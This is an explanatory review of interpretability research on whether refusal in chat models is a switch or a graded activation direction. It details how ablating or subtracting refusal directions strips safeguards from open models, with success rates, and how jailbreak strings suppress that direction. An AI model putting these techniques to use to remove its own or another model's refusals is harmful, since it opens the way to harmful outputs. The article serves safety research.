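# Refusal inside language models: a discrete switch or a graded direction?

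## What refusal is, and what a switch or a direction would each look like

A chat model refuses when it declines a request. Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are language models that developers have trained to hold a conversation. They are neural networks that write text one small piece at a time. If a user asks for help poisoning someone, the model will usually reply that it cannot assist. Models also decline requests that are incomplete or beyond their abilities, and they sometimes decline harmless requests that only look dangerous, which researchers call over-refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals into four broad groups along these lines. Most research on what happens inside models concerns the group of refusals made for safety reasons.

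A neural network is a long calculation, so whatever makes the model refuse one request and answer another must appear in the intermediate numbers, which researchers can read and change. It is an open question whether refusal works like a light switch, with only two settings, or like a dimmer, with a quantity that rises by degrees. The answer affects how the safeguard fails, because a switch would hold under small pressures and then give way all at once, while a graded quantity would weaken a little with every push.

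### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first pretrains the network to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. The network gains knowledge and learns to use language, but it develops no consistent habit of refusing requests. A model with only this training mostly continues whatever text it receives. It also learns distinctions that refusal can use later. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports tests on partly trained networks in which a simple classifier could separate concepts related to trustworthiness early in pretraining.

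Refusal comes from the training after that. In supervised training, the developer shows the model requests paired with good answers, including harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjusts the network to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and the developer adjusts the network to favour those with high grades. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) says that OpenAI traditionally trained models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The resulting boundary can be sharp. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It answered the neutrally worded one in full and flatly refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording.

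A network can produce yes-or-no behavior by applying a cut-off to a graded quantity, so refusal looking like a switch from the outside doesn't mean there is one inside.

The training target has since become less binary. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions. The model learns three kinds of reply from supervised examples: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. In the reinforcement stage, each reply gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A reply with a minor violation (safety 0.5) and good helpfulness (0.8) gets a reward of 0.4, and one with a severe violation gets 0 however helpful it is. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that is also moving from bare refusals towards explanations and safer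 alternatives. Studies of activations mostly use openly downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, because the measurements require access to the network itself.

### Where in the network to look

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer of the network, it represents each token as a list of numbers, typically several thousand, called the activation. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on one token at a time. Both parts add their output to the token's activation instead of replacing it, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

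Before the user's message reaches the network, a chat template wraps it in fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, call the markers after the request the post-instruction tokens. Most studies measure activations at these tokens, often at the last one. They are good places to measure because they are identical for every prompt, so any difference between their activations must come from what precedes them. They also come after the whole request, and the network computes the first word of its reply from the last of them. Joad and colleagues treat the token just before the reply as the model's "decision state". The name implies that the decision happens at one place and time, which still needs testing.

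### Directions, on a sheet of graph paper

An activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, but two dimensions are enough to show the basic ideas. Suppose each prompt is a dot on graph paper. The prompts the model refuses average (5, 5), and the ones it answers average (2, 1). The arrow from the answered average to the refused average runs 3 across and 4 up. This arrow is called the difference-in-means, and computing it is the usual way to find a candidate refusal direction. Its length is 5, so dividing it by 5 gives an arrow of length one, (0.6, 0.8), which is the direction.

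A dot's projection is how far it extends along that direction. A new prompt at (4, 2) has a projection of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The answered average has a projection of 2 and the refused average 7, so the new prompt sits two fifths of the way from the answered average to the refused average along that direction.

Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to activations while the model runs. Adding the whole arrow moves the new dot to (7, 6) and raises its projection from 4 to 9. Directional ablation sets the projection to zero and leaves the rest of the dot's position unchanged, which here moves the dot to (1.6, −1.2). Ablation is cruder than it sounds because it gives every dot the same projection, wherever it started, and in this example zero is below even the average projection for answered prompts.

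A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal state without changing it. It learns from labelled examples to tell, say, refused prompts from answered ones, much like drawing a straight line between two groups of dots on a graph. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, so researchers also test what happens when they change the internal state. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) states the two usual requirements for a direction that controls a behaviour: adding it should induce the behaviour, and ablating it should suppress it. Arditi and colleagues reported a direction that met both requirements in each of 13 chat models.

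The common reason to expect a direction is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of furriness. If an activation has a large projection on the furriness direction, the network is representing its input as strongly furry. A projection can take any value, so the hypothesis makes a graded picture of refusal seem natural, but it does not rule out a switch. The paper also notes that non-linear functions inside the network play a crucial role, and these can turn a gradual input into an abrupt output.

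In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the hypothesis is a family of different claims. A probe and a steering arrow are both lists of numbers of the same length, but they respond differently to a change of units. If the horizontal units on the graph paper are made half as large, every dot's horizontal number doubles, and so does the steering arrow's. The probe's horizontal weight has to halve for the probe to give the same results. Yao and colleagues find a related shift in meaning in the work of Arditi and colleagues, who treated their refusal vector as an arrow with a definite length when adding it and as a line without length when ablating it. Both interventions worked, but they are evidence for somewhat different claims, and only the claim that involves a length concerns degrees.

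### Representation engineering

Much of this toolkit took its present shape in 2023, when Zou, Phan and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*, which named an approach that built on earlier work on word meanings, probes and steering. Mechanistic interpretability, the older programme, tries to explain a network from the bottom up, through individual neurons and the connections between them. Zou and colleagues proposed starting from the top, with patterns of activity across the whole population of neurons. They divided the work into reading, which finds the pattern that goes with a concept, and control, which changes the pattern to change behaviour. A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, keeps the same division.

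They also set out four grades of evidence, borrowed in part from neuroscience and genetics. A correlation shows that a pattern accompanies a concept. Manipulation (strengthening or weakening the pattern) shows that it has effects. If removing the pattern lowers performance, it is necessary. If putting it back restores performance, it is sufficient.

One of their experiments touches on refusal. They used 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions to extract a harm direction from Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, and it classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they added jailbreak text, which is designed to get around refusal and often did. The model still represented the requests as harmful while answering them, so a direction that tracks harm need not be the one that controls refusal.

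Zou and colleagues then strengthened the harm reading by pushing activations that leaned towards "harmful" further that way and activations that leaned towards "harmless" in the opposite direction. Refusal of harmful instructions rose from 65% to 84% under a hand-written jailbreak and from 16% to 83% under an automatically generated one. The model still followed 96% and 92% of harmless instructions, against 98% before. Pushing towards "harmful" on every input did somewhat worse. The conditional push was in effect a switch built by hand on top of a graded reading, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary safety training builds one by itself.

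### Counting refusals

All of these experiments need a way to decide whether a reply is a refusal. A simple method is to check for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues scored a reply as 1 if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and 0 otherwise. Because they knew this method had limits, they added a second score from a judge model, a language model trained to detect harmful content.

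Phrase lists fail in mundane ways. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) had to correct for a list that missed refusals because the replies used a curly apostrophe in "can't". Models that write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text before the answer, seem to use fewer stock phrases. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) labelled 50 replies from one such model by hand; the phrase list caught 36% of the refusals and a judge model caught 84%. Phrase lists can also overcount refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of requests from cybersecurity defenders, phrase patterns found more refusals than human annotators did.

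The scoring failure that matters most for the question of switch or degree appears in *Look Before You Steer* (2026). Its phrase list agreed with an independent judge on only 60% and then 50% of replies at the two strongest levels of steering, because the model had begun to produce repetitive nonsense, which contains no refusal phrases. The scores were therefore unreliable at one end of the curve whose shape would help tell a switch from a graded direction.

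Judge models classify replies more accurately than phrase matching does. Joad and colleagues had three people label replies to 450 prompts that are hard to classify. Where all three agreed, a judge model matched their label 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. The three disagreed on about 11% of the replies, typically ones that asked for clarification, or that stated a limitation and then offered partial help. A better judge model can't resolve these cases because there is no agreed label for it to match.

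Researchers use different rules to decide what counts as a refusal. A reply might give some general background on a dangerous topic and add a warning, but leave out everything usable and never say no. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) classifies this as a refusal, because its rules count a harmful answer stripped of its specifics as one. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, has a separate category, "partial", for limited information with caveats. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, count only replies in which the assistant states that it cannot, will not or may not do the task, so they would not count this one. A yes-or-no score makes any change look like a switch. If a model moved gradually from full help through hedged help to a flat no, the score would jump once, wherever the scorer had drawn the line.

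Collecting only one reply per prompt also hides how much a model's replies vary. Larsen collected 20 replies to each of 876 harmful prompts, at several levels of randomness. With Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of prompts got the same label all 20 times, but for 14% of prompts, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agreed. Some of this variation is noise from the judge. The rest is concentrated where the rules are unclear. About nine in ten copyright requests were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. A switch could produce the large stable majority, but so would a graded quantity if most prompts in the test sets were so clearly harmful that they lay far from the middle of the scale.

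### Three hypotheses and what would separate them

Under the switch hypothesis, the network settles into one of two internal states and stays there. Under the graded-direction hypothesis, refusal becomes steadily more likely as the projection of the network's activations on some direction increases. A mixed possibility is that the internal quantity is graded but affects behaviour through a sharp threshold, so behaviour changes suddenly even though the internal quantity has not jumped. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model of this kind for changes in behaviour generally.

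| Measurement | Switch | Graded direction | Graded quantity, sharp threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations for prompts that run by small steps from harmless to harmful | Two clusters, little between them | A continuous spread | A continuous spread |
| Chance of refusal for one prompt as a push grows | Flat, then a jump | A rise across the whole range | Flat, then a steep rise |
| Effect of taking the push away | The new behaviour stays | The old behaviour returns | The old behaviour returns |

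Each row is harder to test than it looks. Most datasets contain blatantly harmful prompts and plainly innocent ones, and comparing the two produces two clusters almost automatically. A better test measures how the network treats the points in between. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved activations around a circle in small steps, passed each point through several layers and recorded how fast the output changed. A region where the output hardly changes is a basin, in which the layers are moving nearby points closer together, and fast change marks a barrier.

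One study found two basins along the refusal direction of Llama 3 8B Instruct, one holding the activations of refusals and the other those of compliant replies. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a benign request. This is about the closest the evidence comes to a switch. However, the study also found barriers between randomly paired activations from ordinary text, so basins may be a general feature of how layers treat activations rather than something specific to refusal.

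For the second row, Zhang and colleagues offer the clearest graded result. In eight models, they added or subtracted a direction in controlled amounts. Refusal rose with addition and fell with subtraction, and half the amount always moved it less than the full amount. Adding the direction to prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points depending on the model, while random directions of equal length moved it by at most 2 points. A graded direction would produce this pattern, but so would a switch that flips at a different amount for each prompt, because the average over many prompts would still rise smoothly. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the curve for one prompt at a time.

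Even then, the graded direction and the sharp threshold differ only in steepness. In the graph-paper example, answered prompts averaged a projection of 2 and refused ones 7. "Graded" is a fair description if the chance of refusal climbs from 10% to 90% between 3 and 6, and "threshold" is better if the same climb happens between 4.4 and 4.6. Recording log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of not refusing, helps because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1 while log-odds keep changing (90% is about 2.2, 99% about 4.6). Log-odds can therefore show a steady drift towards compliance in a model that still refuses almost every time, whereas a true switch would make them jump.

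The last row is about whether a decision persists once made, which is hard to test because the text already written can also sustain a behaviour. In experiments on harmless behaviours, *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) found that a model pushed into another language mostly kept writing in it after the push ended. But when the researchers began the reply in the new language without a push, the model still continued in it for 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 from an ordinary opening. An opening apology may well sustain a refusal in the same way, so a test for a latched decision has to separate the effect of the activations from that of the text already written.

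## Experiments that remove or add a single direction

Much of the research on refusal directions builds on experiments by Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), whose developers had not all trained refusal in the same way. In each model, the team found a single direction that suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added.

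### The founding experiments

Arditi and colleagues computed the difference-in-means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and each post-instruction token, which gave dozens or hundreds of candidate directions per model. They then used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose one direction that suppressed refusal when removed, produced it when added, and otherwise changed the model's output very little. The final tests used new instructions, so the results do not just reflect a chance fit to the prompts used for selection. Still, a search that keeps whichever direction meets these criteria can only show that such a direction exists, and the researchers describe their work as an existence proof rather than a careful study of how best to find the direction.

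To remove the direction they used directional ablation. If x is an activation and r is the refusal direction, with a length of one, the new activation is

x′ = x − r(r·x)

Here r·x is the projection, so the formula subtracts the part of the activation that lies along r. The team did this throughout the network and at every token, so no layer could put the direction back. To add the direction, they took the whole difference-in-means arrow, d, and added it to the activations at one layer:

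x′ = x + d

They tested ablation on 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, including fraud, malware and disinformation, and addition on 100 everyday instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and few of the everyday ones. In Llama 3 8B, ablation cut the refusal rate on harmful instructions from 95% to 1%. The share of replies that a judge model rated safe fell less, from 97% to 15%, because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one modified model explained that it is round.

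Adding the direction made Gemma 7B refuse some harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, it replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous. When asked for a list of verbs in the present continuous, it responded that the request was illegal and unethical.

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, because removing it largely stops refusals and adding it causes them even for harmless requests. This doesn't mean that the direction produces refusals by itself, because later layers still have to turn it into a refusal.

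### What the direction might represent

After ablation, Llama 3 8B still repeated a refusal sentence word for word when the team asked it to, so the intervention does not just stop the model from producing phrases like "I cannot". It seems to act on something earlier than the choice of words.

The direction may represent something closer to harm than to refusal. In the yoga reply, the model invented a danger as well as declining. Arditi and colleagues also examined four base models, which have had only the first stage of training and don't refuse requests. In these models, harmful prompts already lined up with the chat model's refusal direction, while harmless prompts did not. They suggest that safety training took over an existing feature instead of building a new one, and acknowledge that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger".

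The modified models mostly kept their scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 percentage points. The team attributes this to the questions being close to topics that models refuse. The drop would also be expected if the direction helped with more than refusing.

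These experiments may have created the effect by pushing the network into states it never normally enters. Jailbreaks can help test this because they change only the text. In the smallest Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues examined one machine-generated string that defeats refusal when it follows a harmful request. With the string added, activations for harmful requests aligned with the refusal direction about as weakly as those for harmless requests. Random strings of the same length did not have this effect. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string.

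That result came from one string in one model, but *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) examined four kinds of jailbreak in three models. On average, successful jailbreaks moved activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. Holding the projection onto that direction at its average level for the original harmful requests largely stopped the jailbreaks from working. The refusal direction therefore matters even when nobody edits activations. It also behaves differently from the harm direction that Zou and colleagues measured in Vicuna, which still classified requests as harmful when jailbreak text was added.

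### The system prompt

One result in the founding paper fits poorly with its title. Arditi and colleagues gave 159 harmful requests to models with the refusal direction permanently removed. They counted harmful completions with and without each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

| Model, refusal direction removed | Harmful completions without system prompt | With system prompt |
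|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 79.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 74.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 72B | 79.2% | 78.0% |

The team tested whether the wording of the system prompts explained the difference. Llama 2's default prompt tells the model at some length to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's says only that the model is a helpful assistant. Giving Llama 2's prompt to the two smaller Qwen models in the table barely lowered their rates of harmful completions (to 75.5% and 78.0%). The team then tried 12 different system prompts, and the wording had a large effect on Llama 2 7B but a much smaller one on Qwen 7B. Llama 2 7B averaged 30.0% harmful completions with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9.

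Ablation had fixed the projection onto the refusal direction at zero, so Llama 2's system prompt must produce safe replies through some other part of the activations. Some of the harmless completions may have been vague or evasive answers rather than refusals, but that hardly accounts for a drop from 79.9% to 22.6%. The direction seems necessary for Llama 2 to refuse a bare request, but much less so when the model also has instructions to be careful.

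### Why zero is not neutral

Ablation sets the projection to zero, and it is tempting to read this as "no refusal signal". Suppose that harmful prompts average (6, 1) on the graph paper and harmless prompts average (2, 1), so the refusal direction r is (1, 0). The harmful average has a projection of 6, and ablation gives

(6, 1) − 6 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The harmless average was at (2, 1), so ablation has moved the harmful average past it by half the original distance between the two. Ablation also moves the harmless average to (0, 1), although it was not meant to change anything about harmless prompts. As on the Celsius scale, zero on this axis does not mean that the quantity is absent.

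Subtracting the whole arrow, (4, 0), has a different defect. It moves the harmful average to (2, 1), exactly where the harmless average was, but it also moves the harmless average to (−2, 1). Arditi and colleagues saw this defect in practice, when subtraction stopped refusals about as well as ablation did but made the models worse at predicting ordinary harmless text.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, proposed a correction. A linear function has no constant term, so it gives zero at the origin. An affine function can add a constant, as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit does. Their version removes the projection, puts back the projection of the harmless average, h, and then adds a chosen fraction, α, of the arrow from harmless to harmful:

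x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·h) + αd

In the example, setting α to 0 moves the harmful average to (2, 1), where its projection equals that of the harmless average. Setting α to 1 returns it to (6, 1), and setting α to 0.5 puts it halfway, at (4, 1). A single prompt at (5, 3) moves to (2, 3) when α is 0, so only its projection changes. Plain ablation would move it to (0, 3).

The correction made a large difference in one of the ten models that Marshall and colleagues tested, a version of RWKV. This network carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. Plain ablation reduced its output to strings of digits and fragments of words, but with the correction it wrote coherent text. An experimenter who tried only plain ablation might have concluded that RWKV had no usable refusal direction, when the problem was where ablation had moved the activations.

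Yu and colleagues plotted the projections of harmless prompts and found that they do not centre near zero in Llama 3 8B, but come noticeably closer in Gemma 2B. They warn that zeroing the projection may not stop a model from refusing and may damage its output, and they saw such damage in early small-scale trials. The gap between zero and the harmless average is a real flaw in the method, but it doesn't overturn the original result, since Arditi and colleagues cut refusals to 1% by zeroing the projection in Llama 3 8B, with little loss on other tests. Yu and colleagues used a separate direction for each layer, which may explain why the two teams' results differ.

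The affine version also gives a stricter test of the single-direction claim. Adding the same vector to every prompt preserves the differences between prompts, so a harmful request still has a higher projection than a harmless one. Setting the projection to a fixed level removes that difference. If refusal depended on this projection alone, harmful and harmless prompts set to the same level should be refused equally often. In Llama 3 8B, the two refusal rates were much closer than with plain addition, but they nearly matched only at levels slightly beyond the harmless and harmful averages. In some other models, no form of steering that Marshall and colleagues tried fully controlled refusal. They suggest that their direction may be imperfect or that removing it may not erase all the relevant information. Either way, something about the prompt other than this projection still affected refusal.

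### Newer models

Later work has repeated the experiment on other models, most of them newer than the original 13, and the results have been less uniform. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) removed a single direction from three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured how often they still refused harmful requests. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) subtracted a single direction from three mixture-of-experts models and counted full answers to harmful requests.

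In a mixture-of-experts model, smaller networks called experts replace the feedforward part of a layer. A router sends each token to a few of them, such as 4 out of 32 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Because different tokens go through different calculations, it was not obvious that one direction would work for all of them.

| Model | Measure | Before | After | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
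| OLMo-3 7B | Refusals | 57.5% | 0% | Reblitz-Richardson |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Refusals | 100% | 0% | Reblitz-Richardson |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals | 90% | 47.5% | Reblitz-Richardson |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Full answers | 10% | 94% | Marbut and colleagues |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Full answers | 46% | 92% | Marbut and colleagues |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Full answers | 64% | 90% | Marbut and colleagues |

Llama 3.1 is the clearest exception, since it still refused about half the time. Removing the direction also lowered its accuracy on a 48-question test of moral judgement from 75% to 60.4%, while removing random directions of the same size left accuracy close to 75%. The direction evidently carries information used for more than refusal. The OLMoE result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unmodified model already answered most of the harmful requests.

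Experiments on GPT-OSS-20B have produced contradictory results. Reblitz-Richardson ablated three candidate directions and tested them on varied requests that had not been used to find them. Ablating the direction measured at the end of the prompt turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, while ablating the one measured at the last token of the chain of thought turned none. Ablating a third, averaged over the chain of thought, removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. Scoring based on stock refusal phrases could have counted that as a success.

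Three failed candidates are not enough to establish Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion that no single direction ablates refusal in GPT-OSS-20B. Marbut and colleagues got full answers to 94% of harmful requests by subtracting one direction from the same model. Their judge put nonsense in a separate category, so incoherent text can't explain that figure. Several differences between the studies could matter. Marbut and colleagues searched a larger set of candidates and used different test requests. They also subtracted a vector of a definite length, while Reblitz-Richardson zeroed a projection, and the example above shows how differently those two operations can move the same prompt. Neither study compared both operations on this model, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

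Two interventions that can both be called "removing the refusal direction" had opposite effects on OLMo-3. The 0% in the table comes from changing the network's weights. When Reblitz-Richardson instead zeroed the projection at one layer while the model ran, refusals of 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused, all in fluent text. Zeroing five random directions changed none of these outcomes. One possible explanation, which the paper does not test, is that some requests started with a negative projection. Zeroing lowers positive projections but raises negative ones, so it would have pushed those requests towards refusal.

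A single direction can also come from many components. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson traced how attention heads, the parallel units inside the attention part of a layer, contribute to refusal. The ten most important heads supplied 45% of the total refusal-specific attention contribution, and reaching 80% took 67 heads.

Marbut and colleagues asked the same question about individual experts. A direction computed from one expert's output recovered 78% of the full effect on average when the expert could come from anywhere in the network, but 54% when it had to come from the layer and token position used for the full direction. Experts that the router favoured for harmful prompts were better choices than random ones only in GPT-OSS-20B.

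System prompts mattered here too. Interventions on experts at the fixed position recovered 76% of the full effect with no system prompt and 46% with safety-related prompts. Marbut and colleagues suggest there may be two pathways, in which the feedforward parts largely store refusal learned in training and attention carries refusal prompted by instructions. They did not isolate the attention part, so this remains a guess, but it would help explain what happened with Llama 2.

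In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) found that refusal had not become uniformly harder to remove across five pairs of older and newer releases.

### Why removal cannot identify a switch

These experiments are good evidence that a direction influences refusal, but much weaker evidence about whether it does so by degrees. Suppose the average projection of harmful prompts is 6. If refusal is a switch that flips at 4, ablation stops refusal by moving the projection to 0. Ablation would also stop refusal if the chance of refusal instead climbed steadily from almost nothing at 1 to near certainty at 6. Adding the whole arrow to a harmless prompt has the same problem, because it moves the projection from 2 to 6, where both hypotheses predict refusal. The two hypotheses predict different refusal rates at intermediate projections, which full removal and full addition don't test.

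Arditi and colleagues always had the model produce its most probable next token, which also hides intermediate tendencies to refuse. If a refusal opening has a 51% chance and the alternative 49%, the model opens with the refusal every time, just as it would at 99%. Even an internal quantity that varied smoothly would therefore look like a switch for any single prompt. Joad and colleagues, who compared different types of refusal, similarly noticed that their yes-or-no scores did not capture differences in how the steered models phrased their refusals.

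Arditi and colleagues recorded a finer measure of refusal when they were choosing directions. They estimated the log-odds of refusal from the probability that the reply's first token was one that typically opens that model's refusals. After they added the chosen direction to harmless instructions, the average log-odds were 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, which corresponds to a refusal chance above 99.9%. The average was 1.1 in Qwen 7B, or about 75%, and 0.1 in Llama 3 70B, or about 53%. All three directions count as inducing refusal, because the selection rule required only an average above zero.

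Those intermediate numbers are averages over 32 instructions, so they do not prove that the direction is graded. An intermediate average could also result if half of the instructions flipped firmly to refusal and the rest did not change.

Partial removal is a more direct test of whether refusal is a switch or graded. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the direction at half strength in Llama 3.1, the refusal rate stayed at 90%, and it fell to 47.5% only at full strength. But half strength had already lowered accuracy on the moral judgement test by about 8 points, so it affected the model's computation without changing the refusal rate. These results are consistent with either a switch or a sharp threshold, but two strengths are too few to trace the curve.

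These experiments also don't test whether a refusal, once begun, persists without the intervention, because Arditi and colleagues kept each intervention running for the entire reply.

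## Experiments that look for more than one direction

Arditi and colleagues reported one direction per model because their search was built to return one. Other directions may also control refusal, but nobody had looked for them. Researchers who did look have since reported one direction, five dimensions, and a different direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Most of the conflict between these counts disappears if we separate three questions: how many directions are enough to control refusal, how many directions could control it, and how many kinds of refusal a model has.

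### A toy model with two directions

Suppose a model represents each request by two numbers, u and v, and refuses when u + v exceeds 4. On a graph with u on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis, a harmless request is at (0, 0) and a harmful one is at (3, 3). The harmful request's total is 6, so the model refuses it.

An experimenter who knows only about u sets it to zero. The total falls to 3 and the refusal stops. The experimenter then adds 5 to the u of the harmless request, which raises its total to 5, and the model refuses. Since u passes both of the usual tests, it looks like *the* refusal direction. Another experimenter who knows only about v gets the same results for v.

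Mixtures of the two pass as well. The table applies both tests to five directions, each of length one.

| Direction | Harmful request after ablation | Total | Harmless request after adding 5 times the direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u alone (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | (5, 0) | 5 |
| v alone (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 | (0, 5) | 5 |
| Uneven mixture (0.6, 0.8) | (0.48, −0.36) | 0.12 | (3, 4) | 7 |
| Even mixture (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0) | 0 | (3.5, 3.5) | 7.1 |
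| Opposed (0.71, −0.71) | (3, 3) | 6 | (3.5, −3.5) | 0 |

Every direction between the two axes passes, so infinitely many do. The opposed direction fails because it raises u while lowering v. But the rule inside this model uses only one number, the total, which rises and falls with the projection on the even mixture. Experiments could therefore find many directions that control refusal even if refusal depends on a single underlying quantity.

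The number of directions that suffice also depends on the test prompts. For a more blatant request at (5, 5), ablating u leaves a total of 5, so the model still refuses. Ablating the even mixture brings the total to 0, as before.

### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found a similar arrangement in seven real models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used a gradient search instead of comparing average activations. The search starts from a random direction, measures how well it meets a set of goals, makes the small change that would help most, and repeats. The goals were for the direction to induce refusal when added, suppress it when ablated, and change little else. These are essentially the criteria that Arditi and colleagues used to choose among their candidates.

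Ablating these directions controlled refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means, and it lowered TruthfulQA scores less. For Llama 3 8B, ablating the difference-in-means lowered the score from 52.8% to 48.7%, while ablating the searched direction lowered it to 51.0%. Across the models, the drop was about 40% smaller on average with the searched directions. Some of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw on this test probably came from parts of their direction that are not necessary for refusal.

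Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions, called concept cones. A concept cone contains every mixture of a few perpendicular directions that uses no negative amounts. With two directions, the cone is the quarter of the graph paper between the axes, as in the toy model. With three, it is like the corner of a room. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and they checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random and ablating them one at a time.

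The figure of five dimensions is approximate, though. As the researchers added dimensions, the weakest directions in the cone became much less effective, so the count, unlike a count of parts, depends on how weak a direction can be and still be included. The decline was steep at five dimensions in Gemma 2 2B, and larger Qwen models held up better than smaller ones. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have room for more dimensions, since an activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The count also depends on the test, because nearly all directions in the Qwen cones, even the high-dimensional cones, still induced refusal when added to the model's activations.

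Their definition of a refusal direction also requires that adding more of it never makes refusal less likely. A switch that raises the chance of refusal from 0% to 100% at one strength meets this requirement too, so the requirement is not evidence for a graded direction.

Other groups have since used or extended the idea. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found multi-dimensional refusal subspaces with a different method, including in Qwen 3, a family of reasoning models. It is still unclear how the regions found by different methods relate to each other. *RefusalGuard* (2026) uses the original model's cone for defence, as a fixed reference for tracking how the activations of harmful prompts move during further training.

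### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Perpendicular directions are independent at a single layer, so ablating u there does not change v. But later layers compute new values from the whole activation, so ablating u can change v in those layers. Suppose a later layer of the toy model sets v to 1.5 plus half of u. If u is 3, v becomes 3. If an experimenter ablates u before that layer, v becomes 1.5, even though the two directions are still perpendicular.

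Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They then ablated one direction and measured the cosine between the model's activation and the other. The cosine is 1 when the activation and the direction point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Ablating either direction changed the activation's cosine with the other in later layers.

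The researchers therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined. When the researchers added this condition to the search as a penalty, they still found several directions that controlled refusal, each nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of those found before it, though the later ones were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of these directions together stopped more refusals than ablating one, and ablating four or more stopped more than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

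At least one of these directions also matters when nobody edits activations. The researchers attached machine-generated strings to harmful requests. The strings could weaken this direction, and they bypassed refusal 36% of the time.

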